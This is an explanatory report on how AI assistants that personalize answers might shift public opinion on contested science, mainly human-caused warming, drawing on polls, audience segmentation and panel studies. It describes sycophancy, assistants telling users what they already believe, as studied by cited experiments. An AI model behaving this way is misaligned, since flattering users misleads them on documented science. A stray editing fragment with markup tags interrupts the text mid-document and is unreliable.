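# Estimating how personalized AI answers change public opinion on contested science

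## What a population-level effect of AI answers is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok are consumer products that answer questions in conversation. Some of those questions are about contested science, meaning matters that the public disputes, whether or not scientists do. Human-caused warming is the main example, and others are the safety of vaccines and the effects of wind farms. Scientists largely agree about warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, concluded in 2023 that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". The consensus position is that warming is human-caused and serious. Around half of American adults accept that it is human-caused, depending on how they are asked.

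Unlike a newspaper, an assistant can fit its answer to the person who asks. It may draw on the person's earlier messages, or on a passing remark about a job or a politician. Two people who type the same question can get different answers, and neither sees the other's. To estimate how this affects a country's beliefs, researchers have to combine opinion surveys, records of how people use assistants, audits of the answers and experiments on persuasion, because none of these measures the effect directly.

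### The difference between two averages

The population-level effect of tailored answers is the difference, on a stated date, between the average belief of a population whose assistants tailor their answers and the average belief the same population would hold if the assistants did not. Pollsters can measure only one of these averages, because only one of the two situations exists, so researchers have to estimate the other.

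The world "without" could be one in which assistants give everybody the same answer, or one with no assistants, and the choice can change the sign of the result. Suppose an assistant softens its account of warming for people who doubt it. Their beliefs may end up further from the evidence than if they had received the uniform answer, but closer to it than if they had read the website they would have turned to without an assistant. Many people would not have read a website either. In *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, only 39% of US adults said they hear about global warming in the media at least once a month, and 17% said they hear people they know talk about it that often.

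"Average belief" also has two meanings. Pollsters usually report a share, such as the percentage of people who say that warming is mostly human-caused, while experimenters often average a score from 0 to 100. A firm doubter who moves from 10 to 25 raises the average score but probably still gives a pollster the same answer.

### Why a large effect in an experiment can be tiny in a country

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers arrange for every participant to have one conversation with an assistant, which raises their agreement with the consensus position by 10 points out of 100. Suppose that outside the laboratory, one adult in twenty asks an assistant about climate change in a year, and a third of the initial change remains at the end of that year. Average agreement among all adults has then risen by about a sixth of a point, one sixtieth of the experimental result. The experiment can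 be sound and still give a much larger figure, because it measures the effect on people who have the conversation, and most people do not have it.

Political scientists have long separated these steps as "receive" and "accept", because a message has to reach a person before the person can believe it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) applied the distinction to election campaigns. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once voters saw them. In simulations that included the cost of reaching voters, chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But the paper concluded that chatbots probably posed no substantial threat to democratic societies at the time, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to them. That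 obstacle is smaller when people choose to ask about climate, since nobody has to recruit them. However, these people may differ from those who volunteer for experiments, so a forecaster cannot assume that the same answer changes opinions equally in both groups.

### Why the polls do not reveal the cause

Recent polls show why poll trends alone are not a reliable way to measure the effect of AI answers. AP-NORC's *Most Americans have been affected by extreme heat this year* (2026), from the polling center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, put the share of adults who say climate change is happening at 66% in July 2026, down from 73% in September 2025. A reader looking for an effect of chatbots could have attributed that fall to them. But the 2026 edition of the center's annual energy survey, released later, put the share at 74%, as NCSE's *Acceptance of human-driven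 climate change remains steady in the U.S. population* reported in September. Some of the swing may be due to method, because the energy survey mixed probability and non-probability samples while the July poll used only a probability panel.

Other survey series do not all move in the same direction. In the Yale and George Mason surveys, the share who think global warming is happening fell from 72% in November 2025 to 68% the following April, but the share who think it is mostly human-caused went from 58% to 59%. Jones (2026), in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, found that 44% of adults worried "a great deal" that spring, close to the 2020 record of 46%.

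Even a clear trend in public opinion would have too many possible causes. The share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least monthly has dropped 18 points from its peak early in the decade. The federal government has left international climate agreements and weakened limits on power-plant emissions. In July 2026, 90% of adults told AP-NORC that extreme heat had affected their lives, up from 83% two years before. All this happened while AI assistants were spreading, and a poll measures the combined effect. A lack of change in the polls is no more informative, since equal and opposite influences can cancel out.

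### Tailored wording and tailored position

What an assistant adapts matters as much as whether it adapts. For example, two people might ask, "Is it really us heating the planet, or is it natural cycles?" One is a rancher who has complained to the assistant about federal regulators, and the other is a student who has asked it about climate marches.

When the wording is tailored, a rancher and a student both learn that warming is mostly human-caused. The rancher's answer starts with drought and pasture, acknowledges that the climate has changed naturally in the past, and explains why natural causes do not account for the present warming. The student's answer leaves out the point about past natural change and discusses which emissions matter most. The two answers use different examples and a different tone to make the same factual claim with the same confidence.

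When an assistant tailors its position, the claim itself changes from user to user. The rancher reads that natural cycles may explain most of the warming and that scientists remain divided. The student reads that the collapse of civilization is now certain. Both answers depart from the scientific assessments, the student's by overstating the danger. A rough test for a tailored position is whether the two users would give a pollster different replies if they believed every word they read. Some cases will be borderline, such as one line saying that humans cause the warming, followed by four paragraphs of doubts.

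Tailored wording may bring people's beliefs closer to the evidence, and so to each other, because it addresses each person's own objection while leading everyone towards the same conclusion. In *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) list tailoring to users' needs among the benefits that researchers discuss, and find studies in which conversations with AI reduced skepticism. They also warn that systematic research on uptake and effects remains limited. Accurate answers do not guarantee that beliefs will converge. If most of the people asking already accept the consensus, the answers will mainly strengthen their beliefs and reach few of the people who doubt it.

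Tailored position works differently, since each person would receive support for a view they already hold. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes that users who ask whether movies are getting longer and users who ask whether they are getting shorter are both likely to get agreement. This habit, called sycophancy, comes partly from training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people rate highly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, and concluded that people's taste for agreeable chatbots risks creating "echo chambers". Their topics included gun control and abortion, where much of the disagreement is about values. An assistant that flatters a user's opinion on guns may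 still hold firm on a question with a documented scientific answer, and only audits of climate answers can show whether it does.

### The average can stand still while groups separate

Suppose half of a population scores 40 on the 100-point scale and the other half scores 80. Tailored positions push the lower half down by 5 and the upper half up by 5. The average stays at 60, but the distance between the halves grows from 40 points to 50, so anyone who looked only at the average would miss the effect. Now suppose tailored wording instead raises the lower half by 5 and the upper half by 1. The average rises to 63 and the distance shrinks to 36. A forecast therefore has to include both the change in the average and the change in polarization, meaning here the distance between groups.

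American opinion has already changed in a similar way, with little influence from chatbots. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report Pew Research Center survey results since 2016. The share of adults who say the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity was 45% in 2016 and 48% in 2026. It rose from 66% to 75% among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, and from 20% to 21% among Republicans and those who lean Republican. The gap between the parties therefore widened by 8 points, from 46 to 54, while the overall share rose by only 3. But the gap had already reached 54 points in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI assistants cannot have caused it to widen. The gap can also widen when people switch parties without changing their minds about the climate.

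### What a forecast needs

To estimate the effect of tailored answers, a forecaster needs to know five things: who holds which view, who asks the assistant, what it tells each kind of person, how far the answers shift that person's opinion, and how long the shift lasts. For the first, researchers commonly sort the US public into six segments. Professed interest is a poor guide to who asks. In a survey by Yale and George Mason researchers, 74% of adults said they have at least a little interest in news about the causes of global warming, yet 69% rarely or never discuss the subject with family and friends. Tailoring has no effect if nobody asks, if the tailored answers are the same as the uniform ones, if they change no one's opinion, or if the change has faded by the date being forecast.

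### The starting point in 2026

Estimates of even the first item, who holds which view, depend on the question asked. In the Yale and George Mason survey of April 17–26, 2026, 59% of US adults said that global warming is mostly human-caused. Pew had found 48% on March 16–22. Both surveys used panels of randomly recruited adults, mostly or entirely online, and the 11-point difference is well outside their margins of error. The gap arose because the two teams asked different questions, not because opinion jumped in a month.

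Yale and George Mason define global warming for survey respondents and ask whether it is happening. In April, 68% said yes, 16% said no and 16% said they did not know. Branch's *Climate Change in the American Mind*, written for the National Center for Science Education, describes the next question, which asks respondents to assume that warming is happening and name its cause. Only 7% then said it is not happening, and 6% gave some other reply. So at least 19% of the sample named a cause for warming without having said that it is happening.

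Pew uses a single question to ask whether the Earth is warming and why. According to Branch, in *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*, respondents choose which of three statements comes closest to their view, or say they are not sure. The statements are that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, that it is warming mostly because of natural patterns, and that there is no solid evidence of warming. In March, 12% chose "no solid evidence" and 17% were not sure, so 29% did not name a cause, compared with 13% in the Yale and George Mason survey.

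Two more polls from the same weeks fit the explanation. Gallup asked people to choose between human activities and natural changes, and 64% chose human activities, according to Branch's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*. Research Co. (2026) added the options "a theory that has not yet been proven" and "not sure", much as Pew does, and 48% chose human activities.

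| Survey, 2026 | Mostly human | Mostly natural | Neither | Human share of those naming either cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 64% | 34% | 3% | 65% |
| Yale and George Mason, April | 59% | 27% | 13% | 69% |
| Pew, March | 48% | 22% | 29% | 69% |
| Research Co., April | 48% | 28% | 24% | 63% |

The last column shows that among people who named either cause, Pew's and Yale's respondents chose the human one at the same rate, which resolves the puzzle. People who were unsure might not split the same way if pressed.

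The figure falls further when a survey offers a middle answer. AP-NORC asks about the cause only if respondents say climate change is happening, and lets them answer that humans and nature contribute equally. In July, 57% of that group, or about 38% of all adults, said the cause was mostly or entirely human, and 32% chose the equal mix. *Assessing climate change beliefs* (Greenhill, Leviston and colleagues) compared four survey measures on 897 people and likewise found that leaving out the equal mix changes the results.

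Experiments confirm that format alone can do this. In 2018 Matthew Motta and three colleagues asked 7,019 US adults the question, each in one of eight formats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Do Most Americans Believe in Human-Caused Climate Change?* reports that acceptance of human-caused climate change ranged from 50% in a format like Pew's to 71% with an agree-disagree scale, an explanatory text and no "don't know" option. Among Republicans it ranged from 29% to 61%. The scale made the most difference, perhaps because some people agree with any statement they are shown. The sample was not representative, so the differences between formats are more reliable than the levels.

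*Public opinion on climate change in the USA* (Chen, MacInnis and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, reports that effects were "routinely small" in 110 experiments in telephone surveys. After correction for the number of tests, only 7 to 9% were statistically significant. This is compatible with Motta's finding, because Chen and colleagues mostly changed the order of questions and answers or swapped phrases such as "would" and "could", whereas Motta's team changed which answers people could give. Word choice can still matter. *Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Surveys* (Schwarz, 2014) describes a 2012 experiment in which fewer Republicans believed in "global warming" than in "climate change". Yale and George Mason use "global warming" and still get the higher number, so the term is unlikely to be the reason for it.

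The choice of survey question affects the forecast change as well as the starting point. If an assistant persuades someone who was "not sure" that humans are causing warming, Pew's 48% rises. But that person may already have been in Yale's 59%, because Yale asks people to assume that warming is real before they choose a cause. The same conversations could therefore raise Pew's figure and leave Yale's unchanged. Measured polarization also varies between surveys. Pew and Research Co. both report 48% overall, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans is 54 points in Pew's survey, which counts leaners with the parties, and 33 in Research Co.'s. A forecast that belief in warming will rise by one point means little unless the forecaster specifies the question, the answer options and the groups.

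## Dividing the public into segments by climate opinion

National averages hide differences between people, who would ask an assistant different questions and might react differently to the same answer. Researchers therefore sort the public into segments, which are groups of people with similar beliefs and attitudes on an issue. The standard division for climate opinion in the United States is Global Warming's Six Americas, which researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have tracked since 2008.

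### Building the Six Americas

*Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) describes the original segmentation. The researchers surveyed 2,164 adults in the fall of 2008 and took 36 measures from their answers. These covered beliefs about global warming, involvement in the issue (such as how often people discussed it), behavior, and what people wanted government, companies and citizens to do. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups from patterns in the answers, instead of deciding in advance which answers make someone a doubter.

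The method assumes that everyone belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own probability of giving each answer. Within a group, it treats the answers to different questions as unrelated. If π_k is the share of the population in group k, and p_jk(a_j) is the probability that a member of that group gives answer a_j to question j, then the probability of one person's full set of answers is

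P(a_1, …, a_36) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j p_jk(a_j)

A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that make the actual survey answers most likely. It then calculates the probability that each respondent belongs to each group and assigns the respondent to the most probable one.

Researchers using this method have to choose the number of groups themselves. Maibach and colleagues wanted a result that campaigns could use, so they compared only divisions into five, six and seven groups, and judged six the best.

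The Alarmed are convinced that warming is an urgent threat and have begun to change their own lives. The Concerned are also convinced, but less involved. The Cautious think there is a problem, but are less certain and feel no urgency. The Disengaged have thought little about warming and often answer "don't know". The Doubtful are split evenly among those who think warming is happening, think it is not, or do not know. The Dismissive are as engaged as the Alarmed, but on the opposite side.

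| Segment | Share of adults, 2008 | Agree that humans cause warming | Unwillingness to change opinion (mean, 5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | 88% | 3.77 |
| Concerned | 33% | 79% | 2.95 |
| Cautious | 19% | 49% | 2.41 |
| Disengaged | 12% | 39% | 2.16 |
| Doubtful | 11% | 8% | 3.02 |
| Dismissive | 7% | 1% | 3.69 |

### Sizes and trends

Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal report in *Global Warming’s Six Americas, Fall 2024* that 26% of adults were Alarmed, 28% Concerned and 18% Cautious, which leaves 28% for the Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive together. Ten years earlier, the first three segments were 15%, 32% and 23%. Most of the change therefore took place among people who already thought warming was a problem, while the combined share of the last three segments stayed about the same. These figures are two years old, so a forecast that starts in 2026 should use a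 later edition.

The rise was uneven. *Global Warming’s Six Americas, December 2022*, by Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, reports that the Alarmed reached 33% in September 2021 and fell to 26% by December 2022. A blog post, Internet Brothers' *new polling on climate change denial is out alarm is in* (2020), quotes a Yale figure of 11% for 2015. The Alarmed share in 2024 was 11 points higher than in 2014, 15 points higher than in 2015, and 7 points lower than in 2021. The Alarmed and Concerned together made up 51% in 2008 and 54% in 2024, so the main change over the whole period has been in the intensity of concern.

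Small changes in a segment's size can also come from the questionnaire. When Maibach and colleagues used a 15-question version to reclassify their 2008 respondents from the same answers, the Doubtful shrank from 10.6% to 8.0% and the Disengaged grew from 12.2% to 14.9%. Segment sizes can stay stable while individuals move between segments in both directions, which only panel studies can detect.

### The four-question version

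Few surveys have room for 36 questions, so Chryst, Marlon and colleagues (2018) reduced them to four in *Six Americas short survey*, a version known as SASSY. Respondents rate how worried they are about global warming, how important the issue is to them personally, how much they think it will harm them personally, and how much they think it will harm future generations.

The team started with 14 national surveys conducted between 2008 and 2016 and set three aside for later checks. The other eleven covered about 12,000 people whose segments were already known from the full questionnaire. Using data from 80% of these people, the researchers ranked the questions of the 15-item version by how well they predicted a person's segment. They did this with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that fits many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They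 then added the questions to a simpler regression model one at a time, in ranked order, until it placed roughly 70% of each segment correctly, which took four questions.

On the remaining 20%, SASSY matched the full questionnaire's classification, itself an estimate, for 87% of the Dismissive, 82% of the Disengaged, 73% of the Alarmed, 73% of the Concerned, 71% of the Cautious and 70% of the Doubtful. The paper also gives an average accuracy of 91%, but that figure counts every segment the model correctly ruled out, which is easy when there are six. In a telephone survey in Colorado, the rate for the Disengaged fell to 62%, perhaps because people say "don't know" less often on the phone.

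People's answers also fluctuate. Chryst and colleagues gave SASSY twice to 241 people, 14 to 21 days apart, and the two results correlated at 0.66. Of those first classed as Alarmed, 76% were classed the same way again, compared with 59% of those first classed as Concerned. In an experiment that recorded people's segments before and after a chat with an assistant, many would switch even if the chat had no effect, so the experiment needs a control group that also takes the survey twice.

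### How misclassification distorts a forecast

Suppose a conversation raises agreement with the consensus position by 2 points among the Alarmed and by 10 among the Concerned, and an experiment includes 1,000 of each. In SASSY's test data, 26% of the Alarmed were misclassified as Concerned, and 9% of the Concerned as Alarmed. At those rates, ignoring people from other segments, the group labeled Alarmed will contain 730 people who gain 2 points and 90 who gain 10, for an average of 2.9. The group labeled Concerned will contain 730 people who gain 10 points and 260 who gain 2, for an average of 7.9. Misclassification therefore shrinks the measured difference between the two segments from 8 points to 5.

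Suppose that half of the Alarmed ask an assistant about climate change, but only a tenth of the Concerned do. The true average gain is 1 point in both segments, so the gap between them does not change. A forecaster using the blurred effects would calculate a gain of 1.4 points for the Alarmed and 0.8 for the Concerned, and would predict that the gap will widen. The estimate of the overall average would be much closer, at 1.1 points instead of 1.

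A statistician who knows the error rates can partly undo the blurring, because each measured effect is a weighted average of the true ones:

measured effect for label a = Σ_s P(true segment s | label a) × true effect for s

Six labels give six such equations, and solving them gives the six true effects, but with wider margins of error. The correction assumes that an Alarmed person whom SASSY labels Concerned reacts like any other Alarmed person. This is doubtful, since the people SASSY mislabels are probably those with the mildest answers, who may react much as the Concerned do. If so, the blurring is less severe than in the example.

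### From a national survey to a county

About one American in a thousand lives in Larimer County, Colorado, so a national survey of a thousand people will include roughly one resident. Researchers use multilevel regression and post-stratification to estimate opinion in such places and in small demographic groups.

They begin by pooling several surveys in which they know each respondent's segment, age, sex, education, race and place of residence. From these they fit a regression that predicts the probability of belonging to a segment. For the Alarmed it might look like this:

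log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + age effect + education effect + … + county effect

The model is "multilevel" because it treats the county effects as draws from a common distribution, whose center can depend on known facts such as the last presidential vote. Each county's estimate therefore uses data from other counties as well as its own respondents. A county's own respondents largely determine its estimate if there are hundreds of them, but with only one respondent the estimate stays close to the model's prediction for that kind of county. To estimate all six segments at once, researchers use a version in which the six probabilities add up to one.

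For the post-stratification, they take census counts of every combination of characteristics, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree in Larimer County. They multiply each count by the predicted probability, add up the results and divide by the adult population:

share Alarmed = Σ_c N_c × p_c / Σ_c N_c

Suppose a hypothetical county has 3,000 graduates and 7,000 other adults. If the probability is 35% for graduates and 22% for the others, the estimate is (1,050 + 1,540) / 10,000, or about 26%.

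Weighting corrects only for the characteristics in the census table. For *Can the SASSY survey guide climate-animal health communication in veterinary clinics?*, Amatya, Greenhut and colleagues (2026) put notices with a QR code in the waiting rooms of a Colorado university's animal hospital. Of the 111 clients who took the survey, 68.5% were Alarmed, compared with 26% nationally. The researchers attribute this partly to self-selection, since the clients who took part were probably more interested in the environment than those who didn't. Weighting by age and education would not remove this bias, because the volunteers differ from other people of the same age and education. People who ask an AI assistant about the climate have also selected themselves, and there is no census of them to weight against.

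### What the segments leave out

Maibach and colleagues designed the segments to help campaigns choose an audience, and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind after receiving a message. Their closest measure was how unwilling people said they were to change their opinion. The Alarmed and the Dismissive were the most unwilling, and the Disengaged were the least.

In *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds*, Lee, Kirkland and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample what would change their minds about climate change and received 4,857 written replies. 48% of the Dismissive and 16% of the Cautious answered "nothing", while 24% of the Dismissive and 40% of the Cautious named evidence or information. But the Alarmed and the Doubtful answered "nothing" equally often, at 27%, and the overall association between segment and answer was weak (0.19 for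 "nothing" and 0.09 for evidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association). The replies are also hard to compare, since for many of the Alarmed a change of mind would mean becoming less worried. Lee, Kirkland and colleagues also caution that what people name may not be what changes minds in practice. To find out who is persuadable, researchers have to randomly assign people within each segment to a conversation.

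None of SASSY's four questions is about the causes of warming, which is also a problem for anyone forecasting opinion on them. In 2008, one in five of the Concerned did not agree that humans cause warming. An assistant could convince such a person without changing any of their four answers, so the segment sizes would not change. Chryst and colleagues also tested a six-question version that covers whether warming is happening and what causes it. It correctly placed 80% of the Concerned, 77% of the Cautious and 76% of the Doubtful, and made little difference for the Alarmed. That version, or a separate question about causes, is better for forecasting opinion on causes.

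Worry about climate change is a good basis for dividing people into segments, and *Climate change belief systems across political groups in the United States* (2024) offers a reason. Lee, Goldberg and colleagues analyzed 15 survey waves from 2010 to 2021, with 16,742 respondents, and mapped how 15 beliefs, attitudes and behaviors relate to one another. Worry had the strongest ties to the rest. However, each wave questioned different people, so the data can't be used to tell whether becoming more worried changes a person's view of the causes, or the reverse.

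The borders between segments are partly artificial, too. When SASSY misplaces the Alarmed, it nearly always labels them Concerned, the neighboring segment, as one would expect if the categories divide a continuous range. *From eco-consciousness to apathy* reported the four questions as a single scale, and the answers were consistent enough to justify it (a reliability of 0.81 out of 1). A continuous score avoids losing information at the borders, but it suits the Disengaged badly because "don't know" indicates no opinion rather than a moderate one.

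Outside the United States, the six categories fit some countries better than others. Chryst and colleagues cite a German study that found five segments, none of them dismissive, and a study in Singapore that found three. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* found that five groups gave the best fit in England. SASSY assigns people to the six American segments wherever it is used, so it cannot reveal such differences. Results also vary within one country. In the study of what would change minds, 14% of the Australians were Doubtful, compared with 4% in Richardson, Thaker and Holmes (2023), *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments*. Being Alarmed may also mean different things in different countries. Splinter's *What Would It Take to 'Alarm' Americans About Climate Change?* gives shares from 9% in the Netherlands to 70% in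 Puerto Rico, and speculates that the Dutch feel safer after centuries of holding back floods. If so, their low share is weak evidence of whether they accept the science.

### Party and trust in science as alternatives

Political labels are easier to obtain than segments, but in the 2008 data, political ideology alone explained 12% of the variation in support for climate policies, while segment alone explained 41%. Adding ideology and demographics to segment did not raise the 41%. The comparison somewhat favored the segments, because they included general questions about what government should do on climate. Party may also predict more today than ideology did in 2008. Worry among Republicans fell to a record low of 6% in a 2026 poll, as Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports, which means few Republicans can now be Alarmed.

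People in the same party still differ widely on climate. In Pew's March 2026 survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more US climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). But nearly half of right-leaning adults under 30 said the country was doing too little, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50. A forecaster who gives every Republican the same starting belief would miss this age difference. Party would be even less useful in Australia, where Richardson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between a person's climate segment and political identity.

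Grouping people by their general attitude to science works even less well, at least across issues. Richardson and colleagues sorted 1,054 Australians twice, once with SASSY and once by their attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. The people most concerned about climate change and those most skeptical of it both tended to be enthusiastic about the vaccines, while the middle segments were more hesitant. If a single underlying trust in science drove both attitudes, the climate skeptics would have been skeptical of the vaccines too. Researchers therefore cannot simply apply estimates for climate answers to vaccine answers, even for the same people.

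### From survey answers to chat text

An assistant has only what its users type, not their survey answers. A rancher who asks about drought has not revealed how worried he is for future generations. Assistants may pick up hints of a user's politics, but party doesn't determine climate segment, as the young Republicans show.

The Australian study by Lee and colleagues shows that a language model can identify climate opinions in text. They had a GPT model sort the written replies into themes, and its decisions matched those of two human coders in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the theme and the coder. However, the respondents were answering a direct question about their climate views, and identifying the themes in a reply is easier than inferring which segment its writer belongs to.

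To build a classifier that places users in segments, researchers would need a large group who agree to answer the SASSY questions and share their chat histories. The group would have to include people who never mention the climate, since otherwise the classifier would learn only from those who do. Researchers could train the classifier on some of these users, test it on others, and publish its error rates for each segment, as Chryst and colleagues did for SASSY. The classifier should output a probability for each segment instead of a single label, because many histories will fit several segments about equally well. Forecasters could also use the data to learn how the Doubtful or the Concerned word their questions about warming, so that auditors can test assistants with realistic messages.

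## How climate beliefs change in panel studies

Segment sizes describe the public on a single date. To see how people move between segments over time, researchers need panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly.

### Changes that cancel out

The Democracy Fund Voter Study Group questioned 3,693 American voters in both 2011 and 2019 for its VOTER Survey panel. In that time, 24% changed their minds about whether climate change is happening, counting moves into and out of "not sure". Half of them moved towards accepting it and half moved away, so the total share who thought it was definitely or probably happening rose only from 64% to 67%. On the causes, 31% changed their minds, 17% towards human activity and 14% away from it. Climate was not unusual, since 34% of the panel changed their minds about a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants.

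markup's surrounding notes, not the prose.
- The people, not the statements, do the choosing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In *What Causes People to Change Their Opinion About Climate Change?*, Palm, Lewis and Feng (2017) analyzed a larger panel from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of paid volunteers. In 2010 and again in 2014, 9,500 people chose one of five statements, ranging from one saying that climate change "is not occurring" to one calling it a serious problem that needs immediate action. Of these people, 65% chose the same statement both times, 17% moved to a more concerned one and 18% to a more skeptical one. The overall distribution barely changed. The share choosing the most concerned statement rose from 27.3% to 29.7%, and the share choosing the most skeptical rose from 6.2% to 7.6%.

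European data on other topics look similar. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes distributions of opinion that hardly change from year to year, although individuals in panel studies often change their views.

### When the average moves too

In New Zealand, the changes produced a net rise in belief. *The public's belief in climate change and its human cause are increasing* followed 10,436 people who answered at least three of six annual surveys between 2009 and 2015. On a 1-to-7 scale, average agreement that climate change is real rose from 5.39 to 5.82, and agreement that humans cause it rose from 4.79 to 5.34. On a 100-point scale, belief in human causation rose from 63 to 72, or about 1.5 points a year.

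Milfont, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2021), in *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase*, extended the series to 2018 and to 56,513 people. Older people started from a lower level, but belief rose at a similar rate in every age group, so the rise did not depend on younger people replacing older ones.

Such trends can end. *Widening political gap deepens cracks in NZ climate consensus* (Crawley, 2026) compares New Zealand's 2020 and 2023 election studies and finds a widening gap between left and right and signs that support for climate policy may be weakening. In the *People and Climate Change Report 2025* (Ipsos, 2025), the share of New Zealanders who wanted their country to do more fell from 64% to 54% in one year. These findings are about policy, so belief in the science may have held up better.

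A German panel with waves as recent as mid-2025 shows a similar turning point. *Beyond Shared Thresholds* (Baldzuhn, Mangold and Klein, 2026) uses answers from 1,948 people to ten questions about the country's shift to renewable energy, repeated in 12 waves since 2014. Average support was stable at first and then declined, and people's views spread further apart. People who ended up supporting the far-right AfD had started with views close to those of Christian Democrat and Social Democrat supporters, but became much more hostile to the shift. The study used party preference only from the last wave, so some people may have moved to the AfD because they had turned against the energy policy.

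These questions are closer to disputes over wind power than to disputes over the cause of warming, but the University of Hamburg's *Results from Down2Earth survey* describes a similar shift in German views of the science. The share of the population who doubt that climate change exists was stable from 2015 to 2021 and then grew to 26%. Extending the earlier trend in either country would not have predicted the change.

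### Who changes their mind

Across American panels, Republicans change their answers more often than Democrats. In the Voter Study Group's data, 41% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats changed their minds about whether climate change is happening.

Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan asymmetry in temporal stability of climate change beliefs*, found the same difference at much shorter intervals. They recruited households from a random sample of Oklahoma addresses and surveyed them at the end of every season from 2014 to 2018. According to Forbes' *Study Reveals Wavering In Conservative Climate Beliefs* (2020), 41% of conservatives among the 1,380 participants switched from rejecting to accepting human-caused climate change at some point, and often switched back. Among liberal Democrats, 19% changed sides.

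In the 2010–2014 panel, the difference seems to depend less on party itself than on people's initial views. Among respondents who kept the same party, 91% of Democrats initially accepted that climate change is occurring and calls for action, and 97% of these still did four years later. Republicans were more divided at the start. But of the Democrats who initially wanted more research, 61% changed their position, compared with 49% of such Republicans.

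In both parties, people who differed from their party's usual position tended to move towards it. Palm and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their group, and they point to political news as a factor. A Republican's chance of becoming more skeptical rose by 5.7 percentage points with each step up a four-step scale of interest in public affairs, while a Democrat's fell by 3.3 points.

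In Oklahoma, too, the conservatives who paid the most attention to climate had the least stable beliefs. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that these people are torn between party leaders and scientists, and that their beliefs could still shift towards acceptance. But unstable beliefs can shift either way, and between 2010 and 2014 attentive Republicans moved mostly towards skepticism.

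### How much of the change is noise

Some of these apparent changes occur because people misread questions, click the wrong box, or have no firm view and answer according to their mood. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives a benchmark from a survey that questioned people twice, ten days apart. In 8.1% of cases, a person's two answers to a question fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Few people can have really changed their minds in that time.

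Small errors add up when researchers ask often. Suppose that nobody's belief ever changes, but that everyone has a 4.2% chance of giving the wrong answer each time. About 8% of people will then appear to switch between any two surveys. Over sixteen seasonal surveys, the share who give a wrong answer at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.042)^16 ≈ 0.50

Half of a perfectly stable population would appear to have wavered, which is more than the 41% of Oklahoma's conservatives who appeared to. Real slips are probably concentrated among people who are unsure, so this overstates the problem. Still, 41% is not a good estimate of how many conservatives changed their minds. In *Living the recurring dream*, Jenkins-Smith, Ripberger and the rest of the Oklahoma team explain that they corrected for how attentively and how fast people answered, and that this made them more confident in the difference between the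 parties.

Noise in the answers could also explain why people seemed to move towards their party's view. Some of the Democrats who gave a skeptical answer in 2010 had presumably done so by mistake. When they gave their usual answer four years later, they appeared to have adopted the party's view.

The measured amount of change also depends on how finely researchers divide the answers. Palm and colleagues report that 35% of their whole sample changed their opinion, based on moves between five statements. When the answers are sorted into three broader groups, about 18% of the sample changed. They also report that 18% of people who kept their party changed, but that figure is based on the three groups, so comparing it with the 35% does not show that loyal partisans are steadier.

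### Lasting change or temporary fluctuation

Researchers need at least three waves of a panel to tell a lasting change of opinion from a temporary fluctuation. In 2020 the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared two models of how adults' opinions vary over time. In the settled dispositions model, each person's answers fluctuate around a fixed baseline. In the active updating model, people revise their views and keep the new view until something changes it again.

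Take 100 people who answered "no" and then "yes" to the same question, and another 100 who answered "yes" and then "no". If their dispositions are settled, the order of the two answers carries no information, so both groups are equally likely to say "yes" in the third wave. If people update, the more recent answer is the better guide, and the first group will say "yes" more often. In general, researchers can predict the third answer from the first two:

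third answer = a + b₁ × first answer + b₂ × second answer

Under settled dispositions b₁ equals b₂, and under active updating b₂ is larger.

Kiley and Vaisey applied their test to the General Social Survey, a long-running US study that questioned people three times over four years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, summarizes the results. Answers to 39% of the questions fitted settled dispositions. Answers to most of the others fitted updating, but the lasting changes were small. Adults under 30 updated more than older people.

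The sociologist Philipp Lersch objected that four years may be too short to see people change. He used panels lasting up to 36 years and fitted a separate straight-line trend to each person's answers. He found lasting change on most questions, but people moved by only 0.07 standard deviations on average over ten years.

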